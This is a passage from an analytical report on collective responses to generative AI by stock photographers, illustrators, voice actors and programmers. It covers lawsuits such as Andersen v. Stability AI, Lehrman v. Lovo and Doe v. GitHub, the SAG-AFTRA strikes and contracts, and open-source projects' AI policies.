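| First quarter of 2026 | $21.0 million | Down 47% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $56.1 million | Down 16% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $15.8 million | Down 76% |

Shutterstock's data revenue fell 46 percent, from $172.6 million in the first three quarters of 2025 to $92.9 million in the same months of 2026. Shutterstock (2026) warns that one quarter can mislead because this revenue varies with the timing of deliveries, but this comparison covers three. One possible reason for the fall is that a developer doesn't need to buy the same archive twice.

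Shutterstock's older content business shrank too. secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026) reports that content revenue fell 19 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and subscribers fell from 1,060,000 to 890,000. Licensing gave Shutterstock several good years but did not protect it from competition.

The two agencies also tried to adapt by merging. They announced the deal in January 2025 and predicted savings of $150–200 million a year, mainly in stock content. The US Department of Justice cleared it on February 23, 2026. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) allowed it in May on condition that Shutterstock sell its editorial business, which supplies news, sport and celebrity pictures. Getty ended the agreement that July (CMA, *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans*, 2026). Shutterstock then wrote down its goodwill by $377 million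 over two quarters.

The CMA had no concerns about stock content because it expected large AI firms to compete increasingly with both agencies. Getty's American lawyers could cite that finding as evidence of market harm, though the CMA did not examine whether the competition came from copying.

### Shutterstock's contributors

Most contributors had no chance to refuse before Shutterstock sold their pictures for training. Shutterstock (2024) says that Section 1a of its terms, which lets it develop new features and products, already covered the sales. It posted a notice in its help center when it launched the datasets in July 2021, but did not add an opt-out until January 2023. The opt-out applies only to future datasets.

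Shutterstock pays contributors an average of 20 percent of the revenue from data licenses, divided according to how much of their work each dataset contains. The money arrives as a lump sum from a Contributor Fund, and the account page doesn't list which pictures earned it. Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, estimated a median payment of $0.0069 per image. Across the 615 million images then in the library, that would total about $4.24 million, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023).

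That estimate predates most of the 2023 revenue. Twenty percent of $104 million is $20.8 million, or 2.7 cents for each of the 757 million images in the library that autumn. A photographer with 1,000 pictures would have received about $27. This assumes that every image earned an equal share and ignores video, but no plausible correction would make the sum worth a lawsuit. Doubling the contributors' share would have brought this photographer only another $27.

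Contributors complained about the late opt-out, the small payments and the lack of detail. Adobe received similar complaints in 2023 from contributors whose pictures it had used to train its Firefly generator, and later paid them a bonus. These complaints rarely became organized campaigns. Shutterstock says only about 1 percent of its contributors have opted out of data deals. The rest may be content, but some may never have seen the setting, and others may have seen no point in withdrawing pictures that developers already had.

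The same contributors had organized before. In June 2020, when Shutterstock changed its royalty rates and cut many payments to as little as 10 cents a download, photographers launched a boycott and many disabled their portfolios. Contributors could see that cut on every sale. The fund paid them a small amount they hadn't expected, and if a generator cost them sales, nothing in their accounts identified the cause. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, contributors could easily name the royalty cut as an injury, but not the loss from AI.

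Contract terms mattered too. The session players' union could accuse the labels of breaching a clause that required payment for new uses, whereas Shutterstock's contributors had agreed to a clause that favored the agency. The contributors also had no union, and anyone who objected could leave with a few clicks.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

Illustrators outside the agencies moved much faster. In December 2022, artists filled ArtStation, a website where professionals post portfolios, with images protesting AI art. On January 13, 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the illustrators Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed a proposed class action in San Francisco against Stability, Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt, all of which offered AI image generators. They mobilized five months after the release of Stable Diffusion, or four if the protest counts as the first act.

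The illustrators had evidence that was not available to Shutterstock's contributors. Stability had trained its model on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of nearly six billion links to captioned online images, compiled by a German nonprofit. In September 2022 the startup Spawning released Have I Been Trained, a website that let anyone search the list. Artists could type in their names and see their own pictures within seconds. Stability later argued that Andersen hadn't shown that it used her work, but Judge William Orrick ruled that her search results were enough for her claim to go forward.

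The tool probably also helped trigger a second suit. Kneschke found his photographs in the dataset and asked LAION to remove them. LAION's lawyers refused and billed him for making an unjustified claim, and in 2023 he sued in Hamburg. He lost in 2024 because the court found that German law allowed the copying for scientific research. Many thousands of other artists used the same search and did not sue, so proof of copying can't be enough by itself to make artists sue.

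The three illustrators also had lawyers ready to act. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer, and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm had sued over GitHub's AI coding assistant two months earlier, so they already had a team and much of a legal theory. Because the case was a class action, it needed only a few people willing to be named plaintiffs. All three illustrators had an audience and had publicly criticized AI art, and Ortiz was working with the Concept Art Association, a trade group that was raising money to lobby Congress. In late 2022, someone looking for likely plaintiffs could have found them among the artists publicly protesting AI art.

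The artists' original claims were legally weak despite the publicity they received. In October 2023 Orrick dismissed most of the case, including the copyright claims of the two artists who, unlike Andersen, had not registered their work. The lawyers then added the AI company Runway as a defendant and seven more artists as plaintiffs, including Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter whose name was popular in prompts. They also submitted a list of more than 4,000 artists whose styles Midjourney could allegedly imitate. In August 2024 Orrick let the main copyright claims proceed, including the theory that Stable Diffusion itself contains copies of the training images. Smith rejected a similar theory in London 15 months later, but she had heard the evidence, while Orrick had to assume that the artists' allegations were true.

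Orrick's ruling allowed the parties to begin exchanging evidence. As of late 2025, a jury trial was scheduled for 2027, more than four years after the artists sued. Other image owners have sued without waiting for the result. The car photography company Evox sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

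This case does not fit Olson's theory well. Three artists sued Midjourney six months after it opened to the public, while Disney and Universal waited 35 months, until June 2025. The studios had far more money at stake, but they could wait without losing much. The illustrators were already seeing people type their names into Midjourney.

### Refusing the tools

Most illustrators have not sued anyone. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026. Ninety-nine percent disliked generative AI, and 85 percent never used it in their work. Ninety percent thought it had reduced their earning opportunities, and 54 percent thought it had reduced their income.

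The researchers recruited at an artists' convention and through the lead author's contacts and social networks, which probably attracted people with strong views. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalyzed an earlier survey of 252 practicing American artists, not all of them visual artists, whose views were more mixed. Sixty saw AI purely as a threat, 44 saw it purely as positive, and 55 saw it as both. A forecaster who took the 99 percent figure as typical would overestimate how united artists are.

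Jiang and colleagues found that artists refused AI in many ways. Some chose clients who also rejected it, one gave up Adobe's software, and another recorded the making of each piece to prove that no machine had made it. Others were preparing to change careers. These responses are adaptation or exit, not mobilization, since each person acts alone.

Refusal can still be collective. One illustrator told the researchers that art directors blacklist people caught using AI, and others said that many conventions ban AI art from their sales areas. Such penalties reduce free riding, because an artist who quietly adopts the tool risks losing work. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 queer artists in the United States and describes their refusal as collective resistance that takes continuing work. Artists elsewhere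 have removed their work from public sites or deliberately posted misleading training data. Illustrators who hide their portfolios from scrapers may also become harder for clients to find.

Although 38 percent of the artists in the survey worked in an industry with organized labor, only 12 percent belonged to a union that could use their refusal as leverage in bargaining. Freelancers more often reported that clients discouraged AI, while employees more often reported pressure from managers to use it. Only the employees can bargain collectively, so the next disputes over image generators may start at studios and companies with staff artists.

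### The coalitions of 2024 and 2025

Lobbying came later than the first lawsuits. In Britain, the Creative Rights in AI Coalition launched in December 2024, 28 months after Stable Diffusion's release. Its members included Getty, newspapers, music companies and societies of creators. The government was about to consult on a plan to let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner opted out. The coalition wanted developers to ask permission and to disclose which works they had used. The timing of the launch depended more on the government's timetable than on the technology, as it did for the American seniors' groups that formed once the Medicare bill was in Congress.

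Shutterstock's experience suggests why the default mattered so much to the coalition. If only 1 percent of creators opted out of a national scheme, developers could train on nearly everything without paying. Ministers later stopped calling the plan their preferred option, but musicians, newspapers and members of the House of Lords had also campaigned against it, so it is hard to tell how much influence the coalition had.

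In the United States, the Creators Coalition on AI followed in December 2025, 40 months after the release of Stable Diffusion. Its founders included the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Natasha Lyonne and the director Daniel Kwan. It called for consent and payment when creative work is used to train AI, protection of jobs, and limits on deepfakes. The film industry had the famous names and contacts to start the coalition. Illustrators and stock photographers, whom image generators had affected first, could join a campaign that others had organized.

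## Voice actors: strikes, contracts and lawsuits

Unlike illustrators, the actors who helped start the Creators Coalition on AI already had a large union whose contracts expire on known dates. That union, SAG-AFTRA, represents about 160,000 American performers, including screen actors, voice actors and some singers. Many other voice actors work without a union, recording advertisements, training videos and audiobooks for clients they find online. Both groups face voice cloning, in which software learns how a person sounds from recordings and can then read any text in that voice. Companies were selling such services by 2020, and ElevenLabs made them cheap and popular after opening to the public in January 2023.

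Studios, game companies and advertisers usually own the recordings and also employ the performers, and they can save money by using the same technology. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025, and a year later they were bargaining with actors over when studios could use AI performers.

### Two Hollywood strikes

The 2023 writers' strike was the first test of bargaining over generative AI in Hollywood. The Writers Guild struck on May 2, the day after its contract expired. The studios had answered the guild's AI proposals by offering annual meetings about technology. After 148 days, the studios agreed not to treat AI output as a writer's work and not to require writers to use AI. The two sides left open whether studios could train AI on scripts.

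The actors' contract expired on June 30, 2023. After a short extension, they struck on July 14 and stayed out for 118 days, according to SAG-AFTRA. Streaming pay mattered at least as much as AI in the strike. The union said that studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and reuse the scans forever, which the studios denied.

The settlement required consent and payment for most uses of a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a particular performer. Producers could still use synthetic performers, AI characters that resemble no identifiable actor, if they notified the union and bargained with it. Loeb & Loeb's *Some Object to the AI Provisions of the SAG-AFTRA Tentative Television Deal* (2023) reports that members objected to both replicas and synthetic performers because either could take work from actors.

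Voice actors in television animation gained AI protections without a strike of their own. Their next contract, the union's first for animation voices with such protections, copied much from the film deal. SAG-AFTRA quoted one negotiator as saying, "We were able to ride the wave of our strike victory." Predicting only whether animation actors would strike would not have shown how they got their AI terms.

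### The video game strike

Game performers work under a separate agreement that covers about 2,500 people. It expired in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and had no AI protections, according to Fortune (2024). The two sides extended the old terms month by month while they negotiated, according to The Express Tribune. In September 2023, 98 percent of voting members authorized a strike, but the union did not call it until July 26, 2024, 20 months after the contract expired.

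By then the parties had settled many other issues. In *A.I. Protections Remain the Sticking Point* (2024), SAG-AFTRA complained that the companies would not agree to enforceable language protecting every performer under the contract. Its negotiators said the companies wanted to treat some motion performers' work as mere data.

SAG-AFTRA tried to divide the employers by offering developers interim contracts that included its AI terms. It announced in *80 video games agree to union's A.I. terms* that 80 games had signed, and these contracts kept some members working. The musicians' union had split the record companies in much the same way during its 1942–44 recording ban.

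In May 2025 the union filed an unfair labor practice charge against a subsidiary of Epic Games over a Darth Vader character in *Fortnite* that spoke in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's estate had agreed to this, but the union objected that the company had replaced living voice actors' work without bargaining over it.

The parties reached a deal on June 9, and the union suspended the strike two days later, after 320 days (GamesBeat, *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*, 2025). The Star's *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* (2025) reports that 95 percent of voters approved the contract. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025), companies must get a performer's consent to use a replica, give a "reasonably specific description"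 of the intended use, and report how they used it. Performers are also paid when a replica does work they would have done. Pay rose immediately by about 15 percent.

The previous game strike, which began in October 2016 over pay and other terms, also lasted 11 months. Although it is only one precedent, it would have predicted the length of this strike better than the much shorter film strike.

### The 2026 round

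The film and television contract next expired on June 30, 2026, and this time the actors settled early. Talks opened on February 9 and ended on May 2, according to *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), a statement by AMPTP, the studios' bargaining body. Dalton wrote in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) that a walkout "never seemed to be in the cards".

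Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the new AI terms:

- Producers who want a synthetic performer in a human role must show that it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica. The union can take violations to arbitration and seek more than an actor's pay in damages.
- From July 2027, producers need a performer's consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language.
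- During a strike, producers may not use a replica where consent is required and the performer could refuse to work.
- Producers that license performances to outside companies to train public AI systems must notify the union and, on request, discuss payment, "if any".

The strike clause protects the union's bargaining power. Record companies survived the 1942 recording ban partly on stockpiled recordings, and a library of replicas would never run out. The training clause gives actors information that the musicians' union is suing the record labels to get, but it doesn't guarantee them any money.

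Some members wanted more from the deal. Chuck Slavin, a background actor who had run for union president, told the Los Angeles Times that it "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers", in a story that the Miami Herald republished as *SAG-AFTRA members approve deal with major studios* (2026). RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) reports complaints that the "significant additional value" test is vague, and that members can't strike over AI until 2030. The contract runs for four years instead of the usual three because the studios asked for more stability, according to the union's magazine, *Summer 2026* (2026).

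SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract won a higher percentage of votes than its 2023 contract, but a smaller share of eligible members voted for it. In 2023, 78 percent voted yes on a turnout of 38 percent, so about 30 percent of eligible members voted for the deal. In 2026, over 91 percent voted yes on a turnout of 19.25 percent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so about 18 percent did. Opposition fell even more sharply, from about 8 percent of eligible members to under 2 percent. Low turnout may mean contentment or resignation, but either way few members were ready to fight the contract.

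Animation actors again followed the film deal, approving a contract in October that also runs to June 2030 (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

### How much contract expiry predicts

Contract expiry makes a strike possible, but eight recent rounds of bargaining show that unions often settle without one.

| Contract | Old terms expired | AI terms in the old contract | Strike |
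|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | November 2022 | No | 320 days |
| Film and TV writers | May 2023 | No | 148 days |
| Film and TV actors | June 2023 | No | 118 days |
| TV animation | June 2023 | No | None |
| Commercials | Spring 2025 | Not in detail | None |
| Film and TV writers | May 2026 | Yes | None |
| Film and TV actors | June 2026 | Yes | None |
| TV animation | June 2026 | Yes | None |

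Three of the eight rounds led to a strike, and all three were among the five in which the old contract had few or no AI terms. This suggests that unions strike to establish AI protections and then renegotiate them more peacefully. But three strikes distributed at random across eight rounds would all fall in that group of five about 18 percent of the time. There may also be other reasons some rounds ended without a strike. Film workers had just lost months of pay in 2023, and in 2026 the studios offered the actors a long-sought pension merger and the writers $321 million for their health plan. The true strike rate is probably lower than three in eight, because the eight rounds exclude the directors' guild's 2023 settlement and some smaller contracts that SAG-AFTRA renewed without a strike.

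### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage were voice actors in New York who had taken jobs through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. In July 2023, three days before the actors' strike began, they heard what sounded like Lehrman's voice on a podcast about the Hollywood strikes, though neither had recorded anything for it. *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025) recounts their allegations, which remain untested.

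Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voice-overs, hired Sage and Lehrman through anonymous accounts on Fiverr. In 2019 it paid Sage $400 for what it called test scripts for radio ads. In 2020 it paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings it promised to use only for research. Both actors asked about the planned use before delivering the work. Lovo then sold clones of their voices under the names "Sally Coleman" and "Kyle Snow". Replying to the actors' lawyers, it admitted that the clones came from the Fiverr recordings but said it had permission.

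They sued in May 2024 on behalf of all the actors whose voices Lovo had used without permission. Judge Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss in July 2025.

| Claim | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Playing Sage's recording to investors | Survived | Lovo copied the recording itself |
| Using the recordings for training | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The complaint didn't explain what training involves |
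| Selling speech in the cloned voices | Dismissed | Copyright in a recording doesn't cover imitations of its sound |
| Trademark and false advertising | Dismissed | The actors' voices were their product, not a mark identifying its source |
| New York's publicity statute | Survived | "Voice" includes a digital clone |
| Contract and consumer protection | Survived | Lovo had made written promises about use |

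*AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), a legal commentary (ROP is "right of publicity"), calls the case a reminder of "the hazards of not contracting properly with people you don't employ". Most freelancers would have a weaker contract claim than Lehrman, who had asked for a written guarantee.

New York's publicity statute normally gives people one year to sue after the first publication, even if they learn of it later. Lovo had publicized the clones well over a year before the actors sued. Oetken let the claim continue because the software kept producing new speech in the actors' voices, which could restart the one-year period. If other judges agree, performers who discover a clone late may still have time to sue.

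The actors amended their complaint three weeks after the ruling, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI cases. Lovo then filed for bankruptcy. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and that Oetken paused the case in May 2026. If 1,000 actors split those assets equally, each would get about $245 before legal fees. This supports Jing's argument that small AI firms are rarely worth suing, at least for plaintiffs who want money.

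### From copyright to likeness laws

Copyright protects a particular recording, so another singer can legally record a perfect impression of it. The same federal rule covers imitations made by software. A voice actor whose client owns the recording can't sue even over direct copying, and few freelancers register the recordings they do own. A performer therefore needs a right in the voice itself.

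American courts have long recognized such a right, though often only for stars. In 1988 a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue Ford over an advertisement sung by an imitator, but its reasoning covered distinctive, widely known voices. New York's statute protects any living person, so it suited two actors whose names most listeners wouldn't recognize. Jason Isbell and the other musicians suing Suno rely on the same kind of law.

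Tennessee passed the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act in March 2024. It added voices to an older law on names and images, and it covers companies whose tools mainly serve to produce unauthorized copies of particular people's voices or likenesses. Record labels can also sue on behalf of artists signed to them exclusively, which helps explain the music industry's support. California's AB 2602, also passed in 2024, voids vague contract clauses that would let a digital replica replace a performer's work, if the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. This gives freelancers part of what the video game performers went on strike for.

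The federal NO FAKES bill would give people a national right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would require online platforms to remove unauthorized replicas after a complaint. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2024 and again in April 2025, when SAG-AFTRA's president joined them at a press conference in Congress, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025). Record labels, film studios, YouTube and OpenAI also support it. EFF opposes it, arguing that platforms would remove lawful speech such as parody to avoid liability. The alliance supporting the bill resembles those Trumbull credits with winning protections for diffuse groups. Union dues fund part of the lobbying, and freelancers who pay no dues would also benefit.

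These laws protect a performer's identity but not their employment. A company can replace a narrator with a synthetic voice that blends hundreds of licensed voices and resembles nobody, and neither copyright nor publicity law gives that narrator a claim. Only the union contracts' rules on synthetic performers address this loss, and they cover only union productions.

### Other suits, narrators and sellers

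The Canadian voice actor Bev Standing sued TikTok in 2021, before the Lovo case, over a text-to-speech voice she recognized as her own, and settled within months. In August 2024 two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, sued ElevenLabs over voices they said it had cloned from their recordings. Authors and publishers joined the suit, which settled in 2025. David Greene, a former radio host, sued Google in January 2026 over the male voice in its NotebookLM product, which Google says came from a paid actor. Greene has to prove the resemblance, whereas Lovo had admitted where its clones of Lehrman and Sage came from.

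In early 2023, some narrators found that their agreements with Findaway Voices, an audiobook distributor owned by Spotify, allowed Apple to use their files for machine learning. They complained publicly, SAG-AFTRA intervened, and the companies stopped the practice within weeks. That was much faster than any of the lawsuits, probably because the narrators had a specific clause to object to and a union willing to help.

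Other performers sell the use of their voices. In 2024, Audible invited some narrators to make replicas of their own voices in return for a share of the royalties. Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey both licensed their voices to ElevenLabs in 2025. Actors with famous voices can charge for their names, but narrators with ordinary voices compete against every other voice in the library.

In January 2024, SAG-AFTRA tried collective licensing through a deal with Replica Studios, an AI voice company, that would let members create and license replicas of their voices on agreed terms. The union said affected members had approved the deal, but PC Gamer's *Actors union SAG-AFTRA announces ethical AI agreement with Replica* found many experienced voice actors who felt nobody had consulted them. The dispute suggests that even a union can misjudge whether its members want to bargain over a technology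 or keep it out.

### Voice actors abroad

A consent clause will soon let American actors refuse AI dubbing of their performances, but it doesn't protect dubbing actors in other countries who lose work when an American actor consents. Few of these dubbing actors can strike against a Hollywood studio, so most have lobbied their own governments. In 2023, guilds and associations from many countries formed a coalition called United Voice Artists.

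| Country | Who organized | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Dubbing actors and AMELOC, the commercial announcers' association | Rallied in Mexico City in July 2025 for legal protection of voices |
| Brazil | Dublagem Viva ("Living Dubbing"), a campaign by dubbing professionals | Petitioned and lobbied for rules on AI dubbing |
| Germany | VDS, the voice actors' association | Gathered more than 75,000 signatures by mid-2025 for consent, payment and labeling |
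| India | Association of Voice Artists of India | Pressed for contracts that limit cloning |

The Mexican rally was a response to a video in which the country's electoral authority used a clone of the voice of José Lavat, a celebrated dubbing actor who died in 2018. In Germany, many dubbing actors refused work from Netflix in early 2026 because new contract terms allowed the company to train AI on their recordings. Both groups had worried about AI for years, but they acted when a particular institution did something specific that they could oppose.

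In India, celebrities have brought the successful lawsuits. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court provisionally barred several AI platforms from cloning the singer Arijit Singh's voice. Most working voice artists there lack both the fame and the money for a similar case.

### Lags with and without a union

Different performers faced different products, so the table gives the time to each group's action from a common date, ElevenLabs' public opening in January 2023. It also gives the time from the event that most directly made each action possible.

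| Group | First strike or lawsuit | Months from January 2023 | Months from trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and TV actors, union | July 2023 | 6 | Under 1, from contract expiry |
| Game performers, union | July 2024 | 18 | 20, from contract expiry |
| Lehrman and Sage, non-union work | May 2024 | 16 | 10, from hearing the clone |
| Narrators suing ElevenLabs | August 2024 | 19 | Unknown |

The union groups took 12 months on average and the non-union groups 17.5, but four cases are too few to support much of a comparison. The lags also depend heavily on the starting date. Lehrman and Sage took 49 months to sue if the count starts with press coverage of Lovo's launch in April 2020. The film actors had reasons to strike that had nothing to do with voices. Counting the game performers' strike authorization in September 2023 as their first act would cut their lag from 18 months to 8. The non-union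 average includes only people who sued, and although Lovo advertised that it had used "1000s of voices", the suit against it began with two actors.

How long union members take to strike over a product depends largely on when in their contract cycle it is released. If a release is equally likely at any point in the contract, the average wait until expiry is 18 months for a three-year contract and 24 months for a four-year one. ChatGPT came out only five months before the writers' contract expired, so the writers seemed unusually quick to strike. If a voice product were released in December 2026, film and television actors could not strike over it under their main contract until July 2030, 43 months later, no matter how many jobs it eliminated. But a freelancer could sue over the same product as soon as they heard a clone of their own voice.

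## Programmers: an early lawsuit and little organized resistance

Programmers sued over generative AI before artists, authors, newspapers or record labels did, in the first AI case brought by the lawyers who later represented the illustrators. Four years later the suit has lost its most valuable claim, and programmers have taken little other collective action against tools that now do much of their work.

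Programmers' rights to their work depend heavily on where they write it. As in other industries, employees don't own the code they write on the job. People who write open-source software often own their code but have already licensed it for anyone to read and reuse. Volunteers who answer questions on programming sites have given those sites permanent permission to use their answers.

### Doe v. GitHub

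GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the world's largest host of open-source software. Its Copilot service, developed with OpenAI, suggests blocks of code as a programmer works. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit recounts the allegation by the programmers who sued that the companies trained Copilot on billions of lines of public code, including every public repository (project folder) on GitHub.

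On November 3, 2022, Matthew Butterick and the Joseph Saveri Law Firm filed a proposed class action in San Francisco against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. The plaintiffs were anonymous, and the class might include millions of GitHub users. As far as Butterick (2022) knew, no earlier American class action had challenged how AI systems are trained and what they produce. The suit came 17 months after Copilot's launch in June 2021 (The Stack) and five months after its wider release in June 2022 (Tech Newsday, 2022).

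Open-source licenses usually let people copy code for free on certain conditions. The 11 popular licenses the suit relied on all require anyone who copies the code to keep the author's name and copyright notice. The plaintiffs said Copilot sometimes reproduced their code without either. According to Skadden's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight* (2024), these broad licenses prevented the programmers from bringing some of the direct infringement claims made in other AI cases. They instead sued for breach of the licenses and under Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing "copyright management information" such as an author's name.

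The DMCA claim was worth far more. It carries damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and most courts don't require the work to be registered. Few open-source programmers register theirs. In the original complaint, the plaintiffs assumed three violations for each of Copilot's 1.2 million users, which comes to $9 billion at $2,500 per violation.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Judge Jon Tigar | Dismissed most claims, including fraud, privacy and negligence; kept the license claim and part of the DMCA claim |
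| January 2024 | Tigar | Dismissed the remaining DMCA claim, with permission to amend |
| June 2024 | Tigar | Dismissed the DMCA claim for good; kept the contract claims |
| September 2026 | Ninth Circuit | Upheld the dismissal of the DMCA claim |

Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, lists the claims in the first ruling. Tigar explained the third ruling in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). He read Section 1202 as covering only identical copies and found that the plaintiffs had not shown Copilot producing one. They pointed to a filter GitHub added in July 2022 that lets users block suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Tigar replied that the filter did not make copying of these plaintiffs' code any more likely. They also cited a study of memorization in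 language models, but it had found that Copilot rarely repeats memorized code in ordinary use.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, gave a different reason on September 16, 2026. It held that the programmers could sue because they faced a substantial risk of injury. But it found that Copilot had not removed anything from a copy, because it writes new code that never contained their names or notices. The judges refused to consider whether the companies had removed the notices earlier, while preparing the training data, because the programmers had forfeited that argument, so another group could still raise it. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), written for a technology trade association that had supported the defendants, adds that close similarity can still be evidence that someone removed a notice.

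Two contract claims were not part of the appeal and are still pending. One is that all the defendants broke the open-source licenses, and the other is that GitHub sold licensed material. Even if the programmers win, they may collect little, because it is hard to prove how much money an author lost when free software appeared without credit.

The loss has also affected music publishers. One day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it against their DMCA claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026).

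### A standing organization that declined to join

Programmers had organizations that could have supported the case. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects and enforces their licenses, had already spent 18 months on the Copilot issue when Butterick sued. In June 2022, five months before the lawsuit and the same month as Copilot's wider release, it urged projects to leave GitHub. That boycott was programmers' first collective action against the product.

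The plaintiffs' lawyers consulted Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity, before filing, but it did not join them. In *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022), the Conservancy shares the plaintiffs' anger and asks them to adopt its principles for enforcing licenses, including never putting financial gain first. It also warns that winning the wrong remedies could harm free software.

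EFF went further and opposed the programmers' DMCA claim in court. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) describes the plaintiffs' defeat as a win for programmers. Many people who give code away distrust broad copyright claims, even against companies they dislike. Book and news publishers filed a brief in the appeal, but no free-software organization did. A forecaster who counted the Conservancy as a standing organization would have been right that it would object to Copilot but wrong to expect it to help pay for a class action.

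### Stack Overflow: a strike, then deleted answers

Programmers organized more effectively on Stack Overflow, a site where volunteers answer coding questions. After ChatGPT's release, moderators banned AI-generated answers because so many were wrong. In May 2023 the company that runs the site told them to stop removing posts or suspending users on the ground that the text was AI-generated, and many of them went on strike on June 5.

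IT Brew (2023) reports that by June 9 the strike letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including over 100 of the network's 538 elected moderators. The strikers stopped removing spam, which then stayed on the site for half an hour or more. The company negotiated with the strikers and reached an agreement with them on August 2.

*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2,070 messages about the dispute and interviews with 14 current and former users, moderators and employees. Moderators planned the strike in a private chat group, then called on ordinary users to join. Interviewees traced the anger back to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning. One former moderator thought the same AI problem would not have caused a strike in 2015, when people still trusted the company. The interviews took place more than a year after the strike, and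 people who felt strongly were probably more willing to talk. Still, the findings suggest checking whether an affected group already distrusts the institution introducing the AI, as well as how much harm the AI does.

The next protest was weaker. In May 2024 Stack Overflow agreed to supply its archive to OpenAI, and some users tried to delete their answers or replace them with protest messages. One user told ITPro that moderators reversed the edits within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reports that the company defended the suspensions by citing its terms, under which contributions are "perpetually and irrevocably licensed" to it. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. Most of those users only read the site, so the comparison understates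 the size of the protest.

The moderators in 2023 could withhold work that the company needed every day. The users in 2024 were trying to take back work they had already handed over, and each could act alone, so the company could undo their edits one account at a time.

### How open-source projects protect themselves

Since 2025, the people who run open-source projects, called maintainers, have faced a problem that affects them more directly than AI training does. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which a maintainer must review, and AI tools have made these requests much easier to produce. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that the number of low-quality AI requests that maintainers flagged rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely accepted them and typically closed them within three days. Only 14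 percent of submitters disclosed that they had used AI.

Many projects responded with written rules, most of which allow AI. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora (2026) found 118 AI policies among 1,000 popular projects. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) covers 2,000 popular projects and 36 other well-known projects and organizations.

| | Hora, May 2026 | *We Permit the Use of AI*, September 2026 |
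|---|---|---|
| Projects examined | 1,000 | 2,036 |
| AI policies found | 118 | 281 |
| Policies that allow AI | 78% | 83.3% |
| Policies that forbid or discourage it | 22% | 14.9% |
| Those policies as a share of all projects | About 2.6% | About 2.1% |

The last row shows why bans should be counted as a share of projects. Only about one popular open-source project in 40 or 50 discourages or forbids AI. Open Source Says No, a website that tracks bans, listed 22 projects in November 2026, including the photo manager immich and the browser engine Servo, and someone who read only that list could easily think open source had turned against AI.

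Other projects have limited outside contributions. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) notes that the data-transfer tool curl ended its payments for reports of security flaws, and that GitHub now lets maintainers accept pull requests only from people they have approved. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain several database projects for the Apache Software Foundation, saw contributors submit more than ten pull requests in a day. He used to give newcomers priority because teaching them was an investment in the community. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), he says he will now concentrate on people who use the software.

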